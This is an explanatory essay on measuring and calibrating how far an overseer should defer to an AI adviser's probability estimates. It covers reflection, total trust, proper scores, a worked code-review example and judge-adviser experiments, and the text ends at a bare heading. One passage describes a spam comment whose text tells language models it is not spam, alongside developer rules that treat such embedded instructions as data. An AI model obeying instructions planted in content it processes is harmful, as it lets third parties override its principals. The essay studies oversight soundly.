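# Measuring and calibrating how much one AI system should defer to another's assessments

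## What it means for one system to defer to another

To defer to someone is to let their judgement replace or move one's own. People defer to doctors, mechanics and weather forecasters, and philosophers and statisticians have long argued over when this is reasonable. The same question now arises between AI systems. For example, a software company may use one system to review proposed code changes and another to estimate how likely each change is to contain a fault. The reviewing system can ignore the estimate, move its own judgement part of the way towards it, adopt it outright, or leave the whole decision to the other system.

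The *overseer* is the party that receives an assessment and decides how much to rely on it. It may be a person, a developer or an AI system. The *adviser* is the AI system that gives the assessment. The same system can be the overseer in one exchange and the adviser in the next. The *deference weight* is how far the overseer's judgement moves towards the adviser's when the overseer learns what the adviser thinks. A weight of zero means the overseer's judgement doesn't change, and a weight of one means it ends up the same as the adviser's.

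### Evidence, copying, delegation, obedience

"Trusting" a system can mean four different things that don't always occur together. Suppose the reviewer first estimates a 0.20 chance that a change has a fault, and the adviser then reports 0.90.

The reviewer can treat the report as evidence about the change and weigh it alongside the code and the test results. The reviewer may then settle on 0.60 or 0.85, depending on what those show.

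The reviewer can instead copy the adviser's credence, meaning its degree of belief expressed as a probability. It then replaces its own 0.20 with the adviser's 0.90. This gives the same number as treating the adviser's credence as advice with a weight of one, but whatever the reviewer knew about the tests no longer affects the answer.

Delegation goes further, because the reviewer lets the adviser merge or block the change before knowing which it will choose. The reviewer may never form a credence about that change. The adviser also needs more than good credences. An adviser that estimates faults very well but gives much less weight to a delayed release than the company does will block too many changes.

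Obeying another system is different from deferring to its assessment. If an adviser's output contains the line "block this change", an obedient reviewer blocks the change because of that instruction. It can do so without believing the change should be blocked, just as a person can carry out an order they think is mistaken.

AI developers have written rules for this last case. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks sources of instructions by authority and gives tool outputs and quoted text none by default. A model should treat an instruction inside such material as information. In one example, a model sorting blog comments should still label a comment as spam even though its text tells language models that it is definitely not spam. Anthropic applies the same principle to its Claude models when one instance directs several others. The directing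 instance may give its subagents orders, but it should treat what they send back as input rather than as instructions.

Authority can be delegated, though. OpenAI, for example, lets a user give some authority to a file of project instructions. It also requires autonomous work to stay within an agreed scope, which covers the sub-goals the model may pursue, the side effects that are acceptable, and when the model must stop and ask. Any sub-agent must work within the same scope.

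It is fairly clear what an overseer should do with an adviser's commands, but much less clear how far it should believe the adviser's estimates. Anthropic suggests that Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be more sceptical of unreliable websites. This guidance is sensible, but it doesn't quantify how much to trust each source.

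### Why a feeling of trust is not enough

*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) describes how users who trust a capable assistant too little lose the productivity it could have given them, while users who trust it too much come to rely on it where that is unsafe. The paper is a philosophical argument about human users and reports no measurements, but two of its distinctions also apply when the overseer is a program. First, trust is specific to a task, so one may trust the same party for one job and not for another. Second, reliance, which is prediction from past performance, differs from trust in the fuller sense, which involves beliefs about the other party's motives and commitments. A record of past estimates can support reliance, but it is weaker evidence about an adviser that might have reasons to behave differently next time.

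*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers evaluate AI agents on how well they assess the knowledge and trustworthiness of other agents, and that the field agree on thresholds of competence for each domain before wide deployment. According to the paper, existing evaluations mostly check whether a claim traces back to its source and whether the citations are right. Grading an overseer on how well it judges other agents, however, requires a correct answer to compare its judgment with. Both the judgment and the correct answer need to be numbers, because a phrase like "trusts the adviser a fair amount" is too vague to show how far off the overseer is.

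### The code-review example

In a hypothetical example, a company has 1,000 code changes, of which 200 are faulty. The overseer alone cannot tell which ones are faulty, so it gives each a 0.20 chance of a fault. The adviser sorts the changes into groups.

| Adviser's report | Changes | Faulty | Share faulty | Overseer's squared errors, summed | Adviser's squared errors, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
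| 0.05 | 700 | 35 | 0.05 | 49.00 | 33.25 |
| 0.30 | 150 | 45 | 0.30 | 33.00 | 31.50 |
| 0.90 | 150 | 120 | 0.80 | 78.00 | 25.50 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 | 160.00 | 90.25 |

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events it gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time. The adviser is calibrated when it reports 0.05 or 0.30, but it is overconfident when it reports 0.90, because only 80 per cent of those changes are faulty. The overseer is perfectly calibrated, because it always reports 0.20 and 20 per cent of all changes are faulty. But giving every change the same probability doesn't help anyone decide which one to look at, so we cannot judge whose assessments are better from calibration alone.

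The last two columns use a scoring rule called the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the reported probability that a change is faulty and the outcome, counted as 1 if the change is faulty and 0 if it is sound. Lower scores are better. A report of 0.90 scores 0.01 if the change is faulty and 0.81 if it is sound. Averaged over the 1,000 changes, the overseer scores 0.160 and the adviser 0.090.

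Why square the distance? Because the Brier score is then a *proper scoring rule*, one under which reporting one's real credence gives the best expected score. Suppose a forecaster's real credence is p and it reports r. Its expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when r = p, so any other report worsens the expected score. The absolute difference between report and outcome lacks this property. Its expected value is p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r, which is linear in r, so a forecaster with a credence of 0.30 would do best to report 0. A developer who scored advisers this way would train them to overstate their confidence.

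About three quarters of the adviser's advantage (52.5 of 69.75 points) comes from the 150 changes in the top group, even though that is where it is miscalibrated. Its reports there are too high but still far better than a flat 0.20.

Deferring too little and deferring too much both do harm here. Suppose the overseer has time to inspect 150 changes closely. If it gives the adviser no weight and picks at random, it can expect to find 30 faults, 90 fewer than if it picks the adviser's top group. Now suppose the overseer copies every report, and company policy is to block a change outright above a 0.85 chance of a fault and send it to an engineer below that. The overseer blocks all 150 changes in the top group, expecting 15 to be sound, but 30 are. With the correct figure of 0.80, it would have sent them all to an engineer, so the adviser's error leads to the wrong action on the whole group.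 Copying the adviser's reports of 0.05 and 0.30 does no such harm, so a single level of trust in the adviser would not capture the difference.

### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Philosophers have long disagreed about how an authority's opinion affects one's own reasons. On the *preemption* view, the opinion replaces those reasons, while on the *total evidence* view, one weighs it together with them, perhaps giving it a great deal of weight. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the dispute to AI systems and favors the total evidence view.

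A good argument for preemption is the track-record argument, which Lange traces to the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. If the authority is reliably more accurate than you are, adopting its view makes you as accurate as it is, and mixing in your own view makes you less accurate than that. In the code-review example, for instance, an overseer that averages its own 0.20 with each of the adviser's reports ends up at 0.125, 0.25 and 0.55 for the three groups. Its Brier score is 0.102, which is better than the 0.160 it had alone but worse than the 0.090 it would have had by copying the adviser.

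Deferring to an adviser except when it is wrong works only if the overseer can tell when it is wrong, and an overseer that gives every change the same 0.20 cannot. Adding its own reasons can also lead the overseer to double-count evidence. If both have read the same suspicious line of code, an overseer that adds its suspicion to the adviser's report counts that line twice.

Still, the overseer often has something to add, contrary to what the argument assumes. For example, it may know that the test server was broken on the day the adviser ran its checks. It should then work out what the adviser would have concluded had it known this too, or simply tell the adviser and ask again. The overseer may also know the adviser's record. If it has learned to read each 0.90 from the adviser as 0.80, it scores slightly better than the adviser, which it could not do by copying.

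Lange's own case against preemption rests on three older objections, which Lange thinks are more serious when the authority is an AI system. First, authorities can overlook reasons that a layperson has, and an opaque system with a good record can lead people to assume that it has considered everything. Second, deference can keep people relying on a bad source, especially when the system shapes what they see and gives no sign of uncertainty. Third, someone who discards their own grounds in favor of an unexplained output has no grounds left. Lange's example is a doctor who accepts a diagnosis without knowing which features of the case led to it.

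These arguments are not equally strong here. An adviser that reports 0.30 is showing hesitation in about the most usable form possible, so the complaint about missing warning signs applies mainly to systems that return flat verdicts. The worry about grounds is harder to dismiss. Many current models do print their reasoning, but Marchal and colleagues caution that this text can be a plausible rationalization of an answer the model had already reached. Another of Lange's arguments for total evidence is that human experts who keep weighing their own reasons keep their skills. This matters a lot in a hospital but probably not at all when the overseer is fixed software.

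Instead of preemption, Lange proposes that the user defer by default, except when the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. This is a useful checklist, and an overseer could run most of it automatically, but it is thin as a theory of how much to defer. The exceptions specify when to withhold or revisit deference, but not by how much. When none of them applies, the user "defers", which in practice may be hard to distinguish from preemption.

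Whether any AI system counts as an authority is disputed. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the possibility against Boisseau, a recent critic. Lange also accepts the possibility, but thinks that few current systems would easily qualify and that closely validated medical imaging tools are among those that come close. The label matters little to the overseer. It needs to know how accurate the adviser is on the kind of question at hand, and it will rarely be certain of that.

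This uncertainty does much to settle the dispute. Suppose the overseer is 95 per cent sure that the adviser is the better judge of a certain change, and would otherwise keep its own estimate of 0.20. The adviser reports 0.90. Averaging over the two possibilities gives 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.865. The overseer's original estimate still has some influence, as the total evidence view requires, but the result is close to the 0.90 that preemption would give. The remaining disagreement is about how confident the overseer should be that the adviser is the better judge, here 0.95, and where that number comes from.

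Giving an adviser's assessments the right weight takes several steps, which have to be done in order. The developer first has to define the right weight by choosing a standard. One standard is that the overseer copies every credence the adviser holds. A weaker one is total trust, under which learning that the adviser's estimate is at least t leaves the overseer's own estimate at t or above. The developer then has to measure the weight the overseer actually gives, since it may defer much more or less than intended. The next step is to test whether the measured weights are coherent, because an overseer that weights the same report differently when it is reworded has no single weight to adjust. The developer then has to correct the weights against the adviser's record. Only then is there a sound basis for deciding if the adviser should make the decision itself, whether it concerns one code change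 or the handover of safety work to AI systems.

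## When deferring is right: reflection, total trust and expected accuracy

The simplest standard for deference is to believe whatever the adviser believes. Philosophers call this *reflection*, and they state it as a condition on the overseer's credences before it hears from the adviser. Let π(q) be the overseer's credence in a claim q. Let P stand for the adviser's credences, whatever they turn out to be, and let ρ be one particular set of credences that the adviser might have. The overseer reflects the adviser if, for every q and every ρ,

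π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q).

The vertical bar means "given that". For example, if the overseer learns that the adviser puts the chance of a fault at 0.30, the overseer must put it at 0.30 too.

For recurring kinds of events, this amounts to treating the adviser as calibrated. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, defends doing so even with experts known to be imperfect, because we usually don't know in which direction their numbers are off and can still expect to do better with them than with our own guesses. This is sensible advice for someone checking a weather app, but less useful to an overseer that knows which of the adviser's numbers are off and by how much.

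One can also state reflection using only the adviser's credence in q, rather than its whole set of credences. *Local and global deference* proves that the two versions differ, in effect, only in one kind of example, devised by the philosopher Haim Gaifman.

### Why reflection fails for a modest adviser

Suppose the company has an older and a newer adviser whose credences differ. The overseer plans to defer to whichever was more accurate last month, but nobody has added up the scores yet, so either system could be "the expert". The newer system gives a probability of 0.8 to being the expert. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call an expert *modest* if it is not certain that its own credences are the ones that deserve deference.

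Now let P be the expert's credences and ρ the newer system's credences, and let q be the claim that P = ρ, which is true only if the newer system is the expert. Reflection requires

π(P = ρ | P = ρ) = ρ(P = ρ) = 0.8.

But every claim has probability 1 given that it is true, so the left-hand side is 1. The overseer's credence in the same claim would then have to be both 0.8 and 1. Any figure below 1 leads to the same contradiction, so an overseer that thinks the expert might be modest cannot reflect that expert.

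Reflecting the expert only on whether code is faulty removes the self-referential contradiction but not the underlying problem. Suppose the newer system has credence 0.8 that it is the expert and 0.2 that the older system is. It thinks a change has a 0.95 chance of a fault in the first case and a 0.70 chance in the second, so its overall credence in a fault is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. An overseer that supposes the newer system is the expert and then copies the 0.90 is still allowing for the possibility that the older system is the expert, which it has just ruled out.

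### New Reflection and the anti-expert

The most popular repair, *New Reflection*, removes that allowance. The overseer adopts the credence that the expert would have if it learned that it was the expert:

π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q | P = ρ).

In the example this gives 0.95. The contradiction also disappears, because when q is the claim that P = ρ, both sides equal 1.

Dorst and colleagues accept that deference requires New Reflection but show that it isn't enough. It puts almost no limit on how bad the expert's actual credences can be, and the expert would act on those credences. Their counterexample has two possibilities, which we can treat as a change being faulty or sound. The overseer gives each a probability of 0.5. The expert's credence in a fault is 0.2 if the change is faulty and 0.8 if it is sound.

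An overseer that learns that the expert's credence is 0.2 can infer that the change is faulty. The expert could infer the same if it learned that its own credence was 0.2. Both conditional credences are 1, so the overseer satisfies New Reflection. Yet the expert always considers the wrong answer more likely. If it has to bet on whether the change is faulty, winning 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong, it loses every time, while an overseer that guesses expects to break even. The expert's reports are excellent evidence because one can reverse them, but nobody should let the expert place the bets.

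### Total trust

By their own standard, which is based on decisions, Dorst and colleagues count an overseer as deferring to an adviser if, whatever decision it faces, it would rather have the choice made using the adviser's credences than its own. They call this *valuing* the adviser. The adviser supplies only the probabilities, and the payoffs are always the overseer's.

A decision is a finite list of options, each with a payoff in every possible state of the world. In each state, the adviser picks the option with the highest expected payoff according to its credences in that state. The overseer values the adviser if, for every decision, it expects those picks to have at least as high a payoff as any single option it could choose now. This compares the adviser's picks with what the overseer would choose unaided, not with what it would choose after hearing the adviser's report.

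Nobody can check every possible decision, so it helps to have a condition on the credences themselves. Let X be any quantity, such as the number of faults in a release or the payoff of an option. Write A(X) for the adviser's estimate of X, and E for the overseer's own expectation. The overseer *totally trusts* the adviser if, for every X and every threshold t,

E[X | A(X) ≥ t] ≥ t.

In other words, when the overseer learns that the adviser's estimate is at least t, its own estimate is also at least t. This covers credences too, because we can treat a claim as a quantity that equals 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Applying the rule to −X gives the matching condition for low estimates, E[X | A(X) ≤ t] ≤ t.

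The inequality allows for modest experts. A modest expert may not know that its own estimate is at least t. Learning this should raise the estimate, if it changes it at all, so the overseer has no reason to go below t.

Total trust holds but reflection fails in the following case, again adapted from Dorst and colleagues. The overseer is undecided about whether the change is faulty or sound. The expert's credence in a fault is 0.9 if the change is faulty and 0.2 if it is sound. The expert is modest, and when the overseer learns that the expert's credence is 0.9, it becomes certain of a fault, so it doesn't reflect the expert.

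Total trust holds here for any quantity that equals x if the change is faulty and y if it is sound. When x is greater than y, the expert's estimate is 0.9x + 0.1y if the change is faulty and 0.2x + 0.8y, which is lower, if it is sound. If t lies between these two estimates, an overseer that learns the expert's estimate is at least t can infer that the change is faulty. Its own estimate becomes x, which is above 0.9x + 0.1y and therefore above t. If t is no higher than the lower estimate, the overseer learns nothing and its estimate stays at 0.5x + 0.5y, which is above 0.2x + 0.8y and therefore above t. The same reasoning works when y is greater than x.

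The anti-expert fails this test. When the overseer learns that the anti-expert's credence in a fault is at least 0.8, the overseer's own credence drops to 0.

Dorst and colleagues also prove a result that makes it quick to check which experts can pass. Total trust requires each candidate's credences to be an average of two things: what that candidate would believe on learning that it was the expert, and what the other candidates actually believe. A candidate's doubts about whether it is the expert can therefore move its credences towards the others', but not past them. The overseer's own credences must also be an average of the candidates'. In the good case, 0.9 meets the first condition because 0.875 × 1 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.9. The anti-expert fails it because 0.2 does not lie between 1 and 0.8.

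Total trust is stated for every quantity, even though advisers mostly report probabilities of claims, because a condition on claims alone is not enough. Dorst had conjectured that it would be, but the 2021 paper gives a counterexample with three possible states. In it, the overseer can take an option with the payoffs below or refuse it and get nothing.

| State | Overseer's credence | Payoff | Adviser's credences in states 1, 2, 3 | Adviser's estimate of the payoff |
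|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 29 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.56 | −3 | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.27 | −13 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.6 |

The overseer trusts this adviser on every claim, and even on every claim conditional on another. But the adviser would take the option in all three states, while the overseer expects the option to lose 0.26. So an adviser can earn trust on every yes-or-no question and still be a poor guide to a decision in which a fault may be trivial, annoying or ruinous.

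### Why trust, decisions and accuracy coincide

Dorst and colleagues prove that an overseer totally trusts an adviser exactly when it values the adviser.

Suppose first that total trust fails for some quantity X. On learning that the adviser's estimate is at least t, the overseer would expect X to be some smaller number a. Let s be a fixed sum below t but above both a and every estimate under t that the adviser might have. If the adviser chooses between X and s, it takes X when its estimate is at least t and s otherwise. The overseer expects to get a in the first case and s in the second, which averages less than s. It would expect to do better by taking s without consulting the adviser, so it doesn't value the adviser.

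In the other direction, suppose a decision has two options, and let X be the payoff of the first minus the payoff of the second. The adviser chooses the first option when its estimate of X is at least 0. By total trust, the overseer then also expects X to be at least 0, so it agrees the first option is no worse. The matching condition covers the cases where the adviser chooses the second option. The proof for more than two options is more elaborate but uses the same idea.

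The link to accuracy is more surprising, but a score for forecasts also measures how well a forecaster would bet. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if a change is faulty and is offered at a price c drawn at random between 0 and 1. A forecaster with credence p buys the ticket if c is no more than p. Compared with someone who knows the answer, the forecaster forgoes 1 − c whenever it refuses a ticket on a faulty change and loses c whenever it buys one on a sound change. Averaged over all prices, its shortfall is (1 − p)²/2 if the change is faulty and p²/2 if the change is sound, which is half the Brier score.

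The Brier score measures how well a forecaster would do on bets if every price were equally likely. In 1989, the statistician Mark Schervish showed that other proper scores give more weight to some prices than to others. So for a yes-or-no question, saying that an adviser is at least as accurate on every proper score means that its credences are at least as good to bet on at every price.

Levinstein had used this idea to show that trusting an adviser's credence in a claim is equivalent to expecting it to be at least as accurate as one's own on every proper score. To cover total trust, Dorst and colleagues also needed scores for estimates of quantities, which they took from Catrin Campbell-Moore's extension of Schervish's result. They proved that an overseer totally trusts an adviser about a quantity exactly when it expects the adviser's estimate to be at least as accurate as its own on every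 proper score.

This result takes one quantity at a time. Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, gives a direct proof for all quantities at once. It uses a score devised by Jason Konek, which describes a forecaster by the gambles it would accept. The score is a weighted total of the forecaster's losses on gambles it accepts and the gains it misses on gambles it refuses. When Molinari compares the overseer's score with the adviser's, the gambles on which they agree cancel out, leaving only those that one would accept and the other refuse. If total trust fails on one gamble, it also fails on a region of similar gambles. Under a score that puts most of its weight on that region, the overseer expects to do better than the adviser.

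The condition has to cover every measure of accuracy. Some philosophers hold that the Brier score is the only right one. If they are correct, expecting an adviser to be more accurate isn't a sufficient reason to let it decide. Dorst and colleagues give an example in which the overseer expects the adviser to have a better Brier score on every claim, but on learning that the adviser's credence in a certain claim is at least 0.9, its own credence would be only 0.8. They conclude that we should accept many measures of accuracy. An overseer has a more practical reason to care about more than one score, because its decisions may not be spread evenly over all the prices.

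### Trust on a single question

Because trust is specific to a task, there is also a version of total trust for a single question. For one quantity X, *local* total trust requires both

E[X | A(X) ≥ t] ≥ t and E[X | A(X) ≤ t] ≤ t

for every t. We now have to state the second condition separately, because we can no longer get it by switching to −X.

If an overseer is certain that an adviser is not modest, total trust across all questions is equivalent to reflection, but total trust on a single question is not. *Local Trust*, an online essay based on the work of Dorst and colleagues, shows this with a forecaster, Alice, who predicts whether it will rain.

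| Alice's forecast | How often she gives it | Chance of rain when she does |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

The overall chance of rain is 40 per cent. Anyone who knows this table will treat Alice's 75 per cent as 70, so they don't reflect her. But if they learn only that her forecast is at least 75 per cent, the possible days include those when she is certain of rain and right. The chance of rain is then (1/15 + 7/30) / (1/15 + 1/3), which is exactly 75 per cent. She just passes at this threshold and passes easily at every other.

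Suppose a ticket costs 0.72 and pays 1 if it rains. Alice mistakenly buys it when her forecast is 75 per cent, which loses her 0.02 each time, or about 0.007 per day on average. She also buys it when she is certain of rain, which earns her about 0.019 per day. Her net gain is 0.012 per day. Someone who went by the overall 40 per cent chance of rain would never buy the ticket and would gain nothing.

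It is better still to hear Alice's forecast first, then refuse the ticket if she says 75 per cent and buy it if she is certain. This earns the full 0.019. Unlike reflection, total trust therefore leaves the overseer something to contribute.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, give a more extreme case, in which an overseer is right to hand over a decision in advance but may disagree with it afterwards. The overseer is undecided about whether it will rain, and the adviser's credence will be either 0.6 or 0.4. The overseer thinks the adviser is so underconfident that 0.6 means certain rain and 0.4 means certain dry weather. It should let the adviser handle any bet on rain, whatever the price. But if a ticket that pays 1 in the event of rain costs 0.90 and the adviser's credence is 0.6, the adviser will refuse the ticket, while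 the overseer, knowing that credence, would buy it.

The gap between trust and reflection closes when we consider all questions together, because these include questions about the adviser's own forecasts. Suppose the 0.72 ticket is valid only on days when Alice says 75 per cent. She would still buy it, but the days when she is certain could no longer make up for the loss. Local trust in her about rain covers only bets whose terms don't depend on what she says. An overseer should therefore be careful if other people can see the adviser's reports before deciding what bets to offer.

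For questions with several possible answers, Dorst and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that trusting an adviser on a question is enough to make one prefer its choices in every decision that depends only on that question. They do prove the converse. For a single choice between two options, the short argument about the difference between their payoffs is sufficient.

### Where the code-review adviser fails

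We apply the test to the code-review example, with X equal to 1 if a change is faulty and 0 if it is sound. The adviser gives only three different reports, so we need to check six conditions.

| What the overseer learns | Changes | Faulty | Overseer's credence | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report is at least 0.05 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 | at least 0.05 | Pass |
| Report is at least 0.30 | 300 | 165 | 0.55 | at least 0.30 | Pass |
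| Report is at least 0.90 | 150 | 120 | 0.80 | at least 0.90 | Fail |
| Report is at most 0.90 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 | at most 0.90 | Pass |
| Report is at most 0.30 | 850 | 80 | 0.09 | at most 0.30 | Pass |
| Report is at most 0.05 | 700 | 35 | 0.05 | at most 0.05 | Pass |

The adviser fails the test at just one of its reports. Alice was also overconfident, but her certain forecasts made up for it. This adviser never reports a probability above 0.90, so it has no certain forecasts to do the same. To pass, it would need to have rated another 150 changes at 1.00, and all of them would have to be faulty.

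Whether the failure matters depends on the stakes. Suppose sending a change to an engineer scores 0, blocking a faulty change outright scores 15 because it saves the engineer's time, and blocking a sound one scores −85. Blocking is then better only when the chance of a fault is above 0.85, which is the company's threshold. The adviser puts the chance of a fault in the top group at 0.9, which gives blocking an expected score of 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 85 = 5 per change. The true chance is 0.8, so the expected score is actually 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 85 = −5. If the scores for blocking were 50 and −50 instead, blocking the same changes would have an expected score of 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 50 = 30 per change, even though the adviser's report would be just as wrong.

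The next table gives the total over all 1,000 changes for several pairs of stakes. It compares an overseer that acts on its own flat 0.20 with one that acts on the adviser's raw reports.

| Gain from blocking a faulty change | Cost of blocking a sound one | Blocking pays above | Overseer alone | Acting on the adviser's reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0.10 | 10,000 | 13,500 |
| 75 | 25 | 0.25 | 0 | 9,000 |
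| 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0 | 4,500 |
| 15 | 85 | 0.85 | 0 | −750 |
| 5 | 95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The adviser's reports do harm only when the break-even point is between 0.80 and 0.90. Above 0.90, neither party would block anything. Below 0.80, acting on the reports is at least as good as acting on the overseer's own credence, and usually much better.

This also explains how the adviser can have a much better Brier score and still be the wrong system to rely on for a particular decision. Across the 1,000 changes, the adviser leads the overseer by 69.75 points, gaining 71.25 where the break-even point is outside the range from 0.80 to 0.90 and losing 1.5 where it is inside. The Brier score weights all break-even points equally, so the loss hardly shows. A proper score that gave break-even points in that range 48 times the weight of the others would rank the overseer first. A company that makes nearly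 all its blocking decisions at 0.85 is in effect using such a score.

So the overseer can reasonably use the adviser's raw reports to decide whether to block a change or send it to an engineer, except when the break-even point falls between 0.80 and 0.90. If it treated each report of 0.90 as 0.80, it could use the reports in that range too.

### What the theorems assume

The proofs by Dorst and colleagues and by Molinari cover only finite sets of possibilities. That is enough for the code-review example, which has three reports and two outcomes, and one can usually round a continuous forecast to a finite set of values.

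The theorems also assume that the adviser's choices serve the overseer's goals, which good credences alone don't guarantee.

A more serious assumption is that both parties are Bayesian, meaning they have coherent probabilities and choose whatever has the highest expected payoff. Herrmann and colleagues admit that this rarely holds in practice, particularly for neural networks, whose preferences may be inconsistent or depend on the context. They argue that the analysis is still informative, because if it is hard to justify handing over every decision to an ideal agent that we understand, it will be harder with an opaque one. This is a good argument when the test gives a negative result, but it does much less to support a positive one. If an adviser reports 0.30 for a change and 0.60 for the same change described differently, A(X) isn't a single number, and passing the test on one wording doesn't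 show that the adviser would pass on another.

The overseer may not be an ideal Bayesian either. To apply the test, it needs a credence about each change given each report the adviser might make. Roussos argues that this is unreasonable to demand of real people, because there are too many experts, claims and possible reports, and experts often talk about things their listeners have never considered. He proposes that the listener instead treat the expert's report as a direct constraint on their new credences, which requires no prior opinion about what the expert would say. This makes copying practical for an overseer that has never thought about the question, but it assumes that the adviser deserves to be copied, which total trust was supposed to test.

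Finally, total trust concerns what the overseer expects of the adviser, and the overseer may be mistaken. As the discussion beneath *Local Trust* explains, what counts is how you would respond to Alice's forecasts, not whether she is in fact calibrated. An overseer that wrongly believed 95 per cent of the top group to be faulty would pass the code-review adviser at every threshold. At the 15-and-85 stakes, it would block all 150 changes and lose 750.

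## Measuring the weight from changed answers

Total trust is a standard for how an overseer should respond to an adviser, but the overseer may actually respond quite differently. A developer can find out with the *judge-adviser procedure*, which psychologists use to study how people take advice. The overseer gives a first answer on its own, sees the adviser's answer, and then gives a final answer. The *weight of advice* is the distance the overseer moved, as a share of the distance between its first answer and the advice:

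weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

One way to measure the deference weight is to divide the change in the overseer's estimate by the gap between its initial estimate and the report. In the code-review example, an overseer that starts at 0.20, receives a report of 0.90 and moves to 0.55 has a weight of 0.35/0.70 = 0.5.

That is too low. Of the changes the adviser rates at 0.90, 80 per cent are faulty, so the overseer should move from 0.20 to 0.80, a weight of 0.60/0.70 = 0.86. The adviser's other reports are calibrated, so the overseer should give them a weight of 1.

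| Adviser's report | Correct final credence | Correct weight | Correct weight in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

The last column measures the same movement in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, equal distances correspond to equal amounts of evidence. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 takes about ten times as much evidence as going from 0.50 to 0.54, although both are changes of 0.04 in probability. The first estimate of 0.20 is −1.39 in log-odds, the correct answer of 0.80 is 1.39, and the advice of 0.90 is 2.20, so the weight is 2.77/3.58 = 0.77. Both scales are valid, so a developer who reports a weight needs to say which one it is on.

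No single weight is right for this adviser, and checking only the average can hide a serious error. The correct weights average 0.98 across all 1,000 changes. An overseer that gave every report a weight of 0.98 would match that average, but it would move to 0.89 on the top group and block all 150 changes, because 0.89 is above the company's threshold of 0.85.

### When the formula misleads

The formula divides by the distance between the advice and the first answer. If the two are equal, the weight is undefined, and if they are close, it can be absurd. For example, an overseer that goes from 0.29 to 0.31 after hearing 0.30 has a weight of 2. Experimenters therefore have to discard cases where the two are equal and should be wary of cases where they are close.

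The discarded cases can still matter. Suppose that the overseer and the adviser both start with a 0.20 chance of a fault, or odds of 1 to 4. The overseer now runs its own tests, independent of the adviser's evidence, and they raise its estimate to 0.30. The adviser also reports 0.30, so its evidence multiplied the odds by 1.71, to 3 to 7. The overseer should multiply its own odds of 3 to 7 by the same factor, which raises its estimate to 0.42. The weight of advice can't measure this increase, which comes from combining two independent warnings.

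A negative weight can be correct for the same reason. If the overseer's estimate after its tests is 0.60 and the adviser reports 0.30, the overseer should raise its estimate to 0.72, because 0.30 is still higher than the base rate. Its weight of advice is 0.12/(−0.30) = −0.4. Someone who saw only this number might conclude that the overseer was deliberately going against the advice.

### How good the overseer is

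The right weight also depends on the overseer's own competence. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive it for two parties who estimate the same quantity, such as the number of faults in a release. They assume that both estimates are centred on the truth and that their errors are independent and normally distributed. The best weight is then

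overseer's error variance / (overseer's error variance + adviser's error variance),

where the error variance is the average squared error. If the two are equally good, the overseer should give the advice a weight of 0.5. If the overseer's variance is three times the adviser's, the weight should be 0.75. So the same adviser can deserve different weights from different overseers.

In practice, the overseer has to guess how its error variance compares with the adviser's. Suppose its variance is three times the adviser's, but it believes the two are equal and so averages the two estimates. Averaging cuts its error variance to a third of what it was, while the correct weight would have cut it to a quarter. Copying the adviser's estimate would also have cut it to a third, so an overseer that overrates itself this much gains nothing by including its own estimate.

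By this formula, only a perfect adviser deserves a weight of 1. The code-review overseer should still give most reports a weight of 1, because its own estimate, 0.20, is just the base rate, which the adviser's calibrated reports already reflect. Once the overseer runs its own tests, it has an independent estimate to add, and a weight of 1 is too high.

### Experiments with people and with models

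Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, used the procedure with 118 students, who answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects. The students stated their confidence in each option before and after seeing an answer from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and could win prizes for accurate and calibrated answers. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.37, about 40 per cent below the best single weight of 0.61. Zhang describes this as underweighting by over 50 per cent, but that figure is how much higher the best weight was than the actual one.

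The students' uneven weighting hurt their accuracy more than their low average weight did. Zhang calculated that if they had applied their own average weight of 0.37 uniformly, their Brier score, summed over the four options, would have improved from 0.673 to 0.588. Raising the uniform weight to 0.61 would have improved it only a little further, to 0.556. Many students ignored some advice completely and followed other advice too far. When they gave the adviser's answer a chance of 10 per cent or less, it was right 42 per cent of the time. Zhang also set negative weights to zero, which affected about 6 per cent of the answers. This is simple, but it would erase a justified negative weight like the one above.

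Experimenters can control more with language models than with students. They can delete a model's first answer before asking again and see what difference that makes, whereas a student would remember the answer. They can also invent the adviser and state its accuracy, which determines how far the advice should move the model. If they make the advice right in a randomly chosen half of the cases and the model still follows one source more than another, the quality of the advice can't be the reason. Some trials should contain no advice, because models sometimes change their answers without it.

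### Opposing advice moves models too far

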